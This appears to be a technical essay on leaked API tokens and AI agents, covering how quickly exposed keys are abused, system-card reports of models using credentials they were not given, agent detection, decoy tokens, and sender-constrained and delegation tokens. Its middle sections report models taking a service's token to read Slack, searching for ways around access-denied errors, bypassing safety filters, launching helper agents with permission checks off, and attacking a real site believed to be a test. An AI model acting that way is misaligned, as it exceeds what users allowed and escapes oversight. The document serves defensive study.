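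Other tests show that where a key is leaked greatly affects how soon somebody tries it. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* attributes the abuse to custom scripts. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* cites a test by Cybenari in which the first use of a token leaked on GitHub came within 127 seconds. In an older test, prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, somebody tried the GitHub keys within seconds, but the first attempt on keys at DockerHub, a site for sharing packaged software, took about seven days. Nobody tried the keys on GitLab or Bitbucket. *LLMjacking in the Wild*, a test by Entro Security, which sells protection for such keys, found both scripts and people working by hand.

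On GitHub, scripts already find and use exposed keys so quickly that AI agents can hardly speed up the first use by much. Agents may make more difference in places that scripts miss. The script in hrbrmstr's test worked through a list of likely file names, whereas an agent looking for crime statistics can reach an obscure page and notice a key there. If the number of agents searching such places rises a hundredfold and they search independently, the average time before one of them finds a given key falls to a hundredth. An owner who used to cancel exposed keys within 24 hours would then have to cancel them within about 14 minutes to face the same risk.

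### How often models use credentials without permission

Once a run has found a token, r depends on whether the model uses it. OpenAI's system card for Astra contains some evidence from ordinary programming work. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete that turn while another model simulated the computer's replies. Both models had Codex's normal instructions. An automated monitor flagged misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

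Astra received 34 flags of severity 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Neither model received a flag of severity 4. Astra received fewer flags overall, but the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

One severe case closely resembles the problem of borrowed tokens. A user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages as the service. The user had not given Astra permission to take the token.

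At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 severe flags, compared with about 1,350 for Sol. Running twice as many tasks with Astra would cancel almost all of that improvement. These figures cover all kinds of severe misbehaviour, so they can't simply replace r in the formula. They may also be too low, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

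Models misbehave more often when something blocks their way. In another of OpenAI's tests, where the model had just met a restriction such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at their highest reasoning setting. The test left out the additional safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and most of the situations were low-stakes. Still, an agent looking for a way around a refusal could use somebody else's token.

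Clear rules can help a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult security exercises in a simulation that appeared to have internet access by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it could behave differently outside a test.

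Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, when the company used Mythos internally, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together, these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). The rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because one task can require many completions.

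Sometimes a model can't tell whether it has permission. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a memo and carry out its instructions, and the right response depends on whether the memo is authenticated. Without that information, the two cases look identical to the model, and models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 5.8%. With information about authorisation, they still got both right in only 49%. An agent that finds a key in a file has a similar difficulty, since the key doesn't show who may use it.

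An agent can also mistake a real system for part of a test. OpenAI describes an outside security test in which models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The fictional target had the same name as a real website. One model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and found and used credentials for it. Training a model to respect other people's accounts may not prevent this if the model thinks the account is fictional.

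### Counting the agents

The number of runs is also hard to measure, because scripts can forge User-Agent headers that name AI products. The script that took hrbrmstr's decoy keys used between 43 and 473 forged names in each run, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and xAI's GrokBot. A service that counted by name would have recorded this one ordinary script as many AI crawlers.

The same count would miss agents that don't identify themselves, which is nearly all of them by Arkose Labs' figures. An estimate of agents' share of API traffic therefore depends heavily on how its publisher recognises agents, and companies that sell bot protection have an interest in the result.

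The share of traffic is a poor guide to n, because one run may make thousands of API calls while another reads a few pages and finds a key on one of them. METR reports that the experiments OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, so a single company's tests can bring n close to the middle row of the table.

### Whether defence can keep up

Developers can lower r for all their agents at once. If Codex's instructions and software reduced the use of exposed tokens as much as they reduced break-in attempts in OpenAI's experiments, they would offset a hundredfold rise in n, but only if every operator used such safeguards. If one run in ten lacked them and kept the old r, while r fell a hundredfold in the other nine, the average r would fall only about ninefold, because the unprotected runs would account for most of the remaining risk.

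Cancelling a token stops every caller, regardless of how many there are or what their operators do. Issuers that disable keys within seconds of a report from GitHub would have done so several minutes before the first caller tried the key in the Codatus test. The margin would have been much smaller in the test where the first attempt came within seconds. Scanning public code also doesn't help when a key is taken from a private server. For such keys, hrbrmstr recommends short lifetimes, and points out that a company that replaces its keys every night could leave a thief with a working key for most of a day.

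Decoy tokens become more useful as agents try more tokens. If one exposed token in ten were a decoy that callers couldn't recognise, a caller that tried 14 at random would have a 77% chance (1 − 0.9^14) of setting off at least one alarm. The alarm would reveal the search, but the caller might already have used real tokens.

Defenders can use agents as well. Michael Dalton of OpenAI expects attackers to deploy groups of agents deliberately and recommends using agents to write security fixes quickly enough to keep up, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. Agents could also search for exposed tokens, but a defender who finds one usually has to persuade the issuer or the account holder to cancel it, while a thief can use it immediately. Many of the owners whom Demir and colleagues emailed were slow to act.

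## Recognising an automated caller by its behaviour

If nobody has cancelled an exposed token, the receiving service may still detect unusual calls made with it. The service can check where calls come from, which software sends them, how fast they arrive and what they request. Some of these signals can differ between two callers who send the same token and content, so they give the service information that the token doesn't. But legitimate users also produce almost every suspicious pattern.

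### Signals around an API call

A network address shows which company or internet provider runs the connection, and roughly where it is. A data-centre address could belong to a company's nightly backup or a stranger's agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that websites can't use address and browser name to distinguish people from agents that run on their users' own computers.

Request headers describe the calling software, and contradictions between them can reveal an automated caller. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that 93% of requests from AutoGen, a toolkit for building agents, had two headers that named different browsers. People's browsers normally state a preferred language, but four of the six agents tested almost never did. Ordinary API scripts usually don't state one either.

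Before an encrypted connection starts, the caller's software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of the list vary between programs, so a service can condense it into a short code called a connection fingerprint. The fingerprint can expose a program that claims to be Chrome but connects like a simple script. However, it identifies the networking software, which agents share with other programs. In tests reported in *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), agents and simple bots built with the same tools had identical fingerprints, and ordinary Chrome matched several of the automated set-ups.

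Xu and Li also measured the time between requests on a test shopping site. The median gap was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for bots, presumably because an agent waits for its model to respond before each step. A script that pauses to stay under a rate limit could show the same gap as an agent. Xu and Li consider timing unreliable because it is easy to change.

A jump in the number of calls may mean that a program is copying the whole account, or that the account holder has connected a new app, which downloads everything once at the start. A low volume does not rule out an agent, since it may need only one call to read a particular file.

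The order of calls can suggest that the caller doesn't know the account. Someone who has found a token may check whose it is, then test what it permits, then list the account's contents. A newly installed app may do the same. Elastic, a security software company, lists patterns from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face that looked more like an agent than a careful person. The caller repeated actions that had already succeeded and followed skilled steps with malformed commands. A faulty script can also repeat itself, and Elastic advises using these patterns as context for other alerts rather than as reasons to block a caller.

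The service can compare these signals with the account's own history. Elastic has rules for Amazon's cloud that raise an alert when a long-term key is first used from a new address, or when several addresses use one access token. If CalSync has read Dana's calendar every 15 minutes from the same address for a year, a deletion from an unfamiliar address stands out. But the address may be unfamiliar because CalSync's maker has moved to new servers, or because Dana has started using the token in a script on her new laptop. And if an agent has used the token since Dana created it, the agent's behaviour will look normal for the account.

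### How well detectors work

Several 2026 studies report almost perfect detection of AI agents, but mainly by recording what visitors do inside a web page. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Each agent did 1,000 runs. Scripts in the pages recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and a classifier trained on this data reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often its labels are right.) For example, people moved the mouse continuously, whereas the agents' pointers jumped to where they clicked.

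An API call doesn't load a page, so the service receives no mouse movements or keystrokes. Kang and colleagues tested each kind of evidence separately, so their study comes closer to an API service's situation. They ran six agents and three traditional crawlers (programs that fetch pages by following links) 30 times each, and recruited 30 people for comparison.

| Evidence | Accuracy across all visitor types | F1 score for people | Available from API calls? |
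|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.542 | Yes |
| Connection fingerprint | 76.7% | 0.966 | Yes |
| Request headers | 82.0% | 0.952 | Yes, though often fewer of them |
| Actions inside the page | 100% | 1.000 | No |

Timing worked worst for identifying people. Connections and headers identified people well, but the classifier never correctly identified Google's Gemini agent from either, because its connections looked almost the same as those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. These results may be too optimistic for APIs, because the people and agents in the study used browsers, and the differences between them would probably shrink if both used the same API program. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score from all the evidence combined was still only a little above 0.6, and a caller with somebody else's token may need no more than that many.

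Detectors also do worse on cases missing from their training data. When Wang and colleagues trained without the flight-booking task and then tested on it, the F1 score for page behaviour fell to 0.63. Their classifier can only identify agents it was trained on. *Known By Their Actions*, another 2026 study, tries to identify the model behind an agent, but also relies on trackers inside the page.

Some detectors have no category for agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to classify browser sessions as human or bot, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by Anthropic's Claude. Three detectors each labelled between 30% and 39% of the sessions human, and the fourth labelled none human. The bot data used in training was simulated, so commercial products may do better or worse. When the researchers added an "agent" category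 and trained the detectors on agent sessions, the detectors missed no agent sessions. They recognised the software that controlled the browser rather than signs of an AI model's reasoning, so they might mistake an ordinary script using that software for an agent.

Xu and Li found the opposite error in two of their four classifiers, which labelled 46 and 47 of 360 visits by simple bots as agents. The other two made no such mistakes.

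Defences already in use also let agents through. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues ran six agents on test sites with various defences between January and May 2026. Some agents got past every defence, but the researchers could tell all six from people by combining network, header and browser data.

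A service can ask the caller a question instead of watching its behaviour. Xu and Li propose a CAPTCHA in reverse, which AI models should pass and simple scripts should fail. The caller reads a report of several hundred words and answers a question about it. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two scripts scored 21% and 4%. The test would work over an API because it needs only text. It would show that a model took part, but not which agent was calling or whether the account holder had allowed it. A caller could also use a model for the test and a script for everything after it.

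### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse, but also raises an alarm on 1% of legitimate human sessions and 20% of legitimate automated ones. These rates are invented for the example. The result depends heavily on how many legitimate sessions are automated:

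| | 2% automated | 60% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate human sessions | 979,902 | 399,960 |
| False alarms on them (1%) | 9,799 | 4,000 |
| Legitimate automated sessions | 19,998 | 599,940 |
| False alarms on them (20%) | 4,000 | 119,988 |
| Misuses caught | 90 | 90 |
| All alarms | 13,889 | 124,078 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 0.65% | about 0.07% |

Staff would have to investigate about 154 alarms to find one misuse in the first case, and about 1,380 in the second. The detector is the same in both, but it is less useful in the second because automation, which used to be a warning sign, has become normal. A share of 60% is plausible for many services. Fayolle and colleagues cite estimates that bots already make up 30% to 50% of web traffic, although those figures include unwanted bots.

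Catching all 100 misuses would add only ten true alarms. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could raise at most 90 false alarms in 999,900 legitimate sessions, or about one in 11,000.

The studies are too small to show whether any detector is that accurate. In Xu and Li's test, all four classifiers correctly labelled the 24 human visits, which came from four people. Even if those visits were independent, a detector that mislabels 12% of human visits would have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

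### Who bears the false alarms

In the example, a legitimate automated session is 20 times as likely to cause an alarm as a human one. Automated sessions therefore cause 29% of the false alarms when they make up 2% of legitimate sessions, and 97% when they make up 60%. These alarms affect some people who run their own scripts more than others, because a script that looks suspicious once will probably look suspicious every time it runs.

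*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector that companies can use to find AI agents on their employees' computers. If a developer had changed one setting to send AI requests through the company's own server, every program that ran commands on that computer looked like an agent to the detector.

Websites that detect agents by their behaviour may also mistake people who use assistive technology for agents. Choudhary and colleagues could recognise every agent session from two features, the rate of mouse movements and the variation in how long clicks lasted. Someone who navigates by keyboard or voice may make no mouse movements at all. The study's human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, so it can't show how often the detector would mistake a keyboard user for an agent. Wang and colleagues found that some agents paste text into a form instead of typing it, but dictation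 software and password managers can also fill in a whole field at once. A service that blocks these patterns may lock out people who have no other practical way to use it.

Monitoring behaviour also reduces privacy, even for people who never trigger an alarm. To spot a departure from Dana's habits, the calendar service must keep a record of them, including the addresses she connects from and the hours when she is active. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of 150,000 people, in which users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session. Fayolle and colleagues point out that browser fingerprinting is also a well-known way to track devices. A service that collects more data to catch agents can therefore also identify its human users more easily.

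### Decoy tokens

A decoy token, like the keys researchers have left out to see how soon someone would use them, raises few false alarms because it has no legitimate user. Ordinary sessions wouldn't use the decoy, so they don't add false alarms even if many of them are automated. If the issuer puts a different decoy in each place, the alarm also shows where the caller found the token.

Some alarms will still be harmless. Researchers test exposed keys so they can warn the owners, as Demir's team did with keys on web pages. An alarm shows that somebody tried a token they hadn't been given, but not what they meant to do with it.

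In July 2026, an agent tested the 14 user tokens in a public dataset and then shared them with others. If Hugging Face had made one of those tokens a decoy, the agent's test would have set off an alarm before it shared them.

A decoy token can also expose an agent that its owner trusts. If Dana keeps one among the files on her laptop and her agent tries it, she learns that the agent is using credentials she never gave it, even if its other calls look normal. But a decoy can't reveal a caller that uses only real tokens, such as an agent that misuses the one Dana gave it.

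### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face says it detected the July intrusion by connecting several weak signals. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in security logs.

Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse the full log of the attacker's actions, which it later counted at about 17,600. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from distractions. The company says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own computers, so the credentials in the logs never left the company.

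Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions had failed and "went nowhere". A long run of failures is a useful sign of an automated caller, although a developer testing new software produces one too. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever the agent made a destructive call to a cloud API, it requested only a simulation. An alarm triggered only by actual deletions would have missed those calls.

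Hugging Face had far more evidence than a service usually has about a borrowed token, because the agents had run programs on its servers. But it could not tell from the behaviour it recorded who was running them. That became known only when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials.

### Permission leaves no pattern

A detector can correctly identify an automated caller and still misjudge whether it is misusing the credential. Suppose Dana gives her calendar token to a new agent that runs in a data centre. The agent triggers every alert because it calls at three in the morning from an unfamiliar address with unfamiliar software, although she approved all of it. A stranger's agent might read one week of her meetings through a home internet connection and trigger none. Unusual behaviour is a reason to ask Dana whether she gave permission.

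The service could hold the suspicious call and send a message to her phone asking whether she made it, as banks do with unusual card payments. At the alarm rates in the example, though, it would send between about 154 and 1,380 messages for each misuse it caught, and people who get many needless warnings tend to approve them without reading them. Asking only about deletions, payments and other consequential actions would reduce the number of messages, but the service would then not challenge a stranger's agent that only reads data.

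## Tokens that only their rightful holder can use

A copied bearer token works as well as the original, so a service may be able to detect misuse only from the caller's behaviour. A sender-constrained token works only if the caller proves that it holds a particular secret key. Someone who copies the token from public code or a chat message can't use it without the key.

The proof relies on a key pair, two linked numbers that a program generates together. The program keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but can't create one.

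### DPoP step by step

DPoP adds such a proof to ordinary OAuth calls. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the method, which would work like this for CalSync, Dana's calendar app:

1. CalSync generates a key pair and stores the private key.
2. When CalSync asks the authorisation server for a token, it sends the public key in a message signed with the private key.
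3. The server checks the signature and issues a token tied to a hash of the public key, a short code calculated from it.
4. For each API call, CalSync signs a new proof and sends it in a header next to the token.
5. The calendar service checks the proof and compares its public key with the hash tied to the token.

The token's claims might look like this, with invented details:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
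  "scope": "calendar.write",
  "exp": 1796652600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "kT9v...x2Q" }
}
```

The "cnf" claim, short for confirmation, contains the hash of CalSync's public key. The proof for deleting a meeting, shortened and without its signature, might be:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "x": "m4Rb...", "y": "W81c..." }
}
{
  "jti": "demo-71fQz0pL",
  "htm": "DELETE",
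  "htu": "https://api.calendar.example/events/884",
  "iat": 1796652131,
  "ath": "Pz6d...h0E"
}
```

The "jwk" field is the public key. Below it are a unique identifier, the request's method and address, the time in seconds since the start of 1970, and a hash of the access token. The signature covers all of them, so changing any one invalidates the proof.

### What happens to a copied token

Suppose a stranger's agent finds Dana's token in a public log and tries to delete the meeting. If it sends the token without a proof, the service refuses. If it generates its own key pair and signs a proof, the signature is valid, but the key doesn't match the hash in the token. The service replies with code 401 and may add the explanation "Invalid DPoP key binding". If the agent puts CalSync's public key in the proof, the key matches, but the agent can't produce the signature.

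The agent could also relabel the token as an ordinary bearer token. A service that supports both kinds must reject the relabelled token. But Fett and colleagues expect that a service built without DPoP support would probably accept it, because such services ignore claims they don't recognise. A sender-constrained token therefore protects Dana only at services that check for the key.

If the log also contained an old proof, the agent could try to reuse it, but the proof would work only for the same method and address, and services should accept it only for seconds or minutes. Services can also reject a proof whose identifier they have already seen, although that is difficult when several servers answer calls without sharing records. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so someone who captured a fresh proof for creating an event could use it to create a different event. DPoP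 relies on TLS to prevent such tampering.

Someone who controls the app can sign proofs in advance by writing future times into them. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on an office computer and uses them later from another machine. A service can prevent this by supplying a recent, unpredictable value that each proof must include. *EPOP* (2026), a draft for systems that don't use web requests, objects that supplying this value takes an extra exchange and requires servers to keep records for each client.

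DPoP brings back the request signatures that OAuth 2.0 dropped. Servers now need only the public key to check a signature, so a provider doesn't have to copy secrets to each one. Developers still have to write or install software that signs every request.

### Mutual TLS and device-bound sessions

Mutual TLS checks the key when the encrypted connection opens. Usually only the server presents a certificate, a file containing its public key, and proves that it has the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, a 2020 standard by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, requires the caller to do this too. The authorisation server ties the token to a hash of the caller's certificate, and the receiving service compares that hash with the hash of the certificate used on the connection. If they differ, the service rejects the request with a 401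 error. Callers can create their own certificates, because the service only checks that the certificate matches the one tied to the token.

This method suits servers better than browsers, which typically respond to a certificate request by showing the user an intrusive menu of certificates. A service must request the certificate before it receives the token, so it will often handle these calls at a separate address. Some services end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, a machine that distributes traffic, which must then pass on the certificate details securely. Replacing a certificate also invalidates every token tied to the old one.

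Session cookies also need protection, because malware can copy them from a browser's files. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) states that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system. Google's Chrome browser therefore creates a key pair in the computer's security hardware, which never releases the private key. The website issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove that it has the private key before it can get new ones. A thief can still use a stolen cookie until it expires (Delitz, 2025, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*).

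| | DPoP | Mutual TLS | Device-bound sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | OAuth tokens | OAuth tokens | Session cookies |
| The caller must | Sign every request | Use the same certificate for every connection | Use a supporting browser and, for now, suitable hardware |
| The service must | Check each proof against the token | Request certificates and check them against the token | Add addresses for registering and renewing sessions |
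| A copied credential without the key | Fails | Fails | Works until the cookie expires |

Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in the theft of protected Google sessions but give no figures. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* reports that support on Macs is arriving gradually. Browsers without the feature still use ordinary cookies, so websites can adopt it without locking anybody out, but some users remain unprotected.

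### A year or ten minutes

A short lifetime doesn't prevent copying, but it limits how long a copy works. Suppose an account holder has one token that lasts a year and another that lasts ten minutes:

| | One year | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left if a thief copies it at a random moment | Six months | Five minutes |
| Time left if someone first tries it eight minutes after its issue | Almost a year | Two minutes |
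| Calls possible over its whole life, at one every 3.2 seconds | About 9.9 million | About 190 |
| Tokens needed for a year of continuous access | 1 | 52,560 |

In the Codatus test, the first contact with newly public code typically came after eight minutes, so a ten-minute token left in public code would usually be close to expiry before anyone tried it. But the scripts that took hrbrmstr's decoy keys tried them ten seconds later. With a new token, they would have had almost the full ten minutes. The median gap between agents' requests in Xu and Li's study was 3.2 seconds, so that is plenty of time to copy private messages or create another credential.

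Software that renews short-lived tokens automatically often relies on a long-lived refresh token, which is more valuable to a thief than the tokens it renews. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to replace the refresh token each time it is used by an app that can't securely store a secret of its own. Anthropic's *Authentication*, the guide to calling its Claude models, warns that a long-lived secret can undermine the security of the short-lived tokens derived from it.

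### Limits on actions and locations

Narrow scopes limit what someone with a copied token can do, but an agent's permissions may grow as it works. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises programs to request only the scopes they need. If a call fails for lack of a scope, the server should name the missing scope, and a program acting for a user should request a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. After several requests, one token may permit everything the agent has needed so far. An account holder could limit this by using separate tokens for separate tasks.

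MCP servers must also reject tokens issued for other services. This stops someone who copies a token at one server from using it at another, but not from using it at the server it was issued for.

Some providers let customers restrict which network addresses a credential works from. Anthropic recommends this to limit where a leaked key can be used. The restriction doesn't stop an agent inside an allowed network from using the credential, and employees who travel need an approved route into that network.

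### Brokers that keep the secret from the agent

A credential broker is a program between the agent and the services it calls. TRM Labs, which makes tools for tracing cryptocurrency, describes a broker it built for its own agents in *Never give an AI agent a credential*. The agent sends its API call with a placeholder instead of a key. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the call. The service receives an ordinary valid key, so it doesn't need to change anything.

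If the agent prints the placeholder in a log or posts it on a message board, the real key stays secret. Placeholders would have prevented many of the careless leaks that Chen and colleagues found in agents' add-on packages.

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, proposes giving agents short-lived substitute credentials with narrow permissions. The agentgateway project (2026), which develops gateway software for agents, prefers to have the broker make every call, because even a temporary credential is a secret that the agent could reuse or leak. But that broker has to handle all the traffic, and if it fails, the agents lose access. It also gives thieves a single place to attack. The Salesloft theft showed how much damage can follow when one company holds tokens for many others.

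A broker can also carry out a harmful request without leaking the key. Suppose malicious text on a web page causes Dana's agent to try to cancel all her meetings. The agent sends the deletion requests to the broker. The broker normally permits the agent to edit the calendar, so it attaches the real key and the meetings are deleted.

Onyx, which sells AI software to companies, recommends having the broker allow, refuse or pause each request. Routine reading can go ahead, while a person approves consequential actions such as sending an email. The approval step would stop the mass deletion if Dana were paying attention. The agent can't take the credential elsewhere, but it can still misuse it through the broker wherever the rules allow, so Onyx goes too far when it says that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

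A broker also doesn't stop an agent from using a stranger's token it finds online. To prevent this, the operator would have to block calls that bypass the broker and make the broker reject any credential it didn't supply.

### When the agent can use the key

DPoP offers less protection when a hostile program runs alongside the app that holds the key. The program may be able to copy a key stored in an ordinary file. It can't extract a key from security hardware, but Fett and colleagues warn that it can still use the key to sign new proofs while the app is online.

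An agent on Dana's laptop may have the same access without being malicious. If she lets it run programs, it may be able to use CalSync's token together with CalSync's key. An agent that controls her browser doesn't need to find the key, because Chrome renews the cookie in the background. Device binding still helps by tying the access to the laptop. If the agent sends the cookie to another machine, the copy soon stops working.

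Developers can also defeat the protection by accident. If a developer saves the private key in the same folder as the token and publishes the folder, anyone can use both.

If the 14 Hugging Face tokens in the public dataset had been sender-constrained, and their keys had not been published with them, the agent's test would have failed. In the Salesloft theft, the outcome would have depended on where Salesloft kept the keys. Salesloft would have needed both keys and tokens to connect to its customers' accounts, and thieves who got both could have copied the same data.

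Sender-constrained tokens also don't distinguish Dana from an agent she has authorised. If the agent works through CalSync, its proof is valid and the log names Dana. The proof shows that the caller could use the key, but not who chose the action. It also wouldn't distinguish between a company's agents if they all share one credential, which *WAG* (2026), a draft standard for agents that connect to business software, describes as the usual practice.

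### What providers use in 2026

The biggest AI companies now offer short-lived tokens, but still accept ordinary keys. Anthropic lets customers choose a key's lifetime, from three hours to no expiry, unless their organisation sets a maximum. Its alternative for company software is workload identity federation. A program gets a short-lived Anthropic token by presenting a short-lived identity token from a provider the company already uses, such as Amazon or Google Cloud. The Anthropic token is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires.

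Anthropic has a separate method for iPhone and Mac apps. An installed app uses Apple's App Attest service to prove that it is genuine and unmodified, then receives a token that lasts an hour and permits only calls to Claude's messaging API.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange and adds an option that uses mutual TLS. The program sends its short-lived token with a client certificate that the customer's organisation has chosen to trust. Someone who stole only the token could not make calls this way. OpenAI requires an accepted certificate for the call but, unlike Campbell and colleagues' standard, doesn't state that it must be the same one the program used to get the token.

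According to Semicolony's *DPoP*, the FAPI 2.0 rules for open banking don't accept bearer tokens alone, whereas the login providers Auth0 and Okta offer DPoP as an option.

MCP still depends on bearer tokens. Its July 2026 rules make authorisation optional, but programs that follow them must send a bearer token with every web request. Servers running on the user's computer should instead get credentials from their environment, where other programs may be able to read them. The rules recommend short-lived access tokens but don't require them. The project acknowledges that a thief with a stolen token can send requests that "appear legitimate".

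Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* (2026), published in March, mentioned a DPoP proposal under review but did not prioritize it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (2026), from August, made DPoP a priority. In November, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers still listed finishing the DPoP specification as future work. They moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and have not promised that it will include DPoP. They are also discussing a way to show whether a person is present, which DPoP does not do.

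### Why simple keys persist

The November roadmap says that existing MCP servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". One reason is that MCP's authorisation process is designed for a person with a browser who can approve access. An agent that runs overnight has nobody available to do this, so its operator gives it a credential that lasts through the night.

Keys are also much easier to set up than federation, which requires Anthropic's customers to configure a service account, a trusted issuer and a rule connecting the two. That setup makes sense for a company that already manages identities for its software, but less sense for someone running a script on a laptop. Anthropic recommends keys for getting started quickly.

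DPoP also makes small experiments harder, as OAuth 1.0's signatures did. The receiving service has to support DPoP too, so a careful customer can't adopt it alone. A provider that issues free keys to public statistics may decide the extra protection isn't worth the trouble.

Brokers may prolong the use of simple keys, because they reduce the risk of leaks without requiring any change at the receiving service. TRM Labs could protect its agents' keys without waiting for each API provider to support DPoP, but anyone who copies one of those keys from somewhere else can still use it.

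## Tokens that name the agent and the person who authorised it

When Dana's agent works through CalSync, the log shows only Dana's name, even if DPoP protects the token. The calendar service can identify the agent acting for her only if a party it trusts adds the agent's name to the token or the request. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in which party adds the name.

### One token exchange from start to finish

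Suppose Dana wants an agent called assistant-7 to read her work calendar and nothing else. The calendar service's authorisation server follows the 2020 token exchange standard, which lets a program hand in tokens it already has and get a different one back. The exchange could go like this:

1. The company that runs assistant-7 gives the agent a credential of its own, a short-lived token that the company signs. The authorisation server already has the company's public key.
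2. Dana logs in at the authorisation server and agrees that the company's software may read her calendars. The server issues a token that represents her grant.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the server and asks for access to the work calendar only.
4. The server validates both tokens and checks whether its rules let assistant-7 act for Dana.
5. The server replies with a new token that names both of them.
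6. The agent sends the new token to the calendar service, which returns the week's entries.

The request in step 3 might contain these parameters, with invented values and one parameter to a line:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=demo-dana-grant-8Kq2
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=demo-assistant7-Vx4p
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
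resource=https://api.calendar.example
scope=calendar.work.read
```

The subject is the person whose rights the agent wants to use, and the actor is the agent. If the agent left out its own token, the server could still issue one that named only Dana, which would be impersonation instead of delegation. The new token's claims might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "aud": "https://api.calendar.example",
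  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7@agents.example" },
  "scope": "calendar.work.read",
  "exp": 1796652600
}
```

### What the service can check, log and revoke

If assistant-7 tries to delete a meeting, the service refuses, because the token only permits reading. This would have stopped the agent in the earlier example, which deleted a meeting when Dana had asked it to list them. But this works only if the server offers a scope that narrow. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, traces an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests to concern about coarse, fixed scopes. The extension lets a program describe the access it wants in more detail than a single word allows.

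The log can now contain both names:

```
2026-12-07T14:02:11Z user=dana@example.com actor=assistant-7@agents.example GET /v1/calendars/work/events 200
```

If the agent misbehaves, the service can block it for every customer at once, not only Dana. Withdrawing Dana's grant may take effect more slowly, because the exchange standard doesn't link the new token to the ones the agent exchanged for it. Unless the server passes the cancellation on, the agent can keep reading until its token expires.

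Even this narrow token would let the agent read ten years of entries when Dana only wanted a briefing on next week.

### When the agent calls a second agent

Suppose assistant-7 asks another company's agent, scheduler-3, to find a free hour. The easy way to give scheduler-3 access is to pass on assistant-7's token. If it is a bearer token, scheduler-3 can use it, and the calls will be logged as assistant-7's.

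A second exchange keeps the record straight. scheduler-3 hands in the token it received from assistant-7 as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token. The server then nests the names:

```
"sub": "dana@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "scheduler-3@planner.example",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7@agents.example" }
}
```

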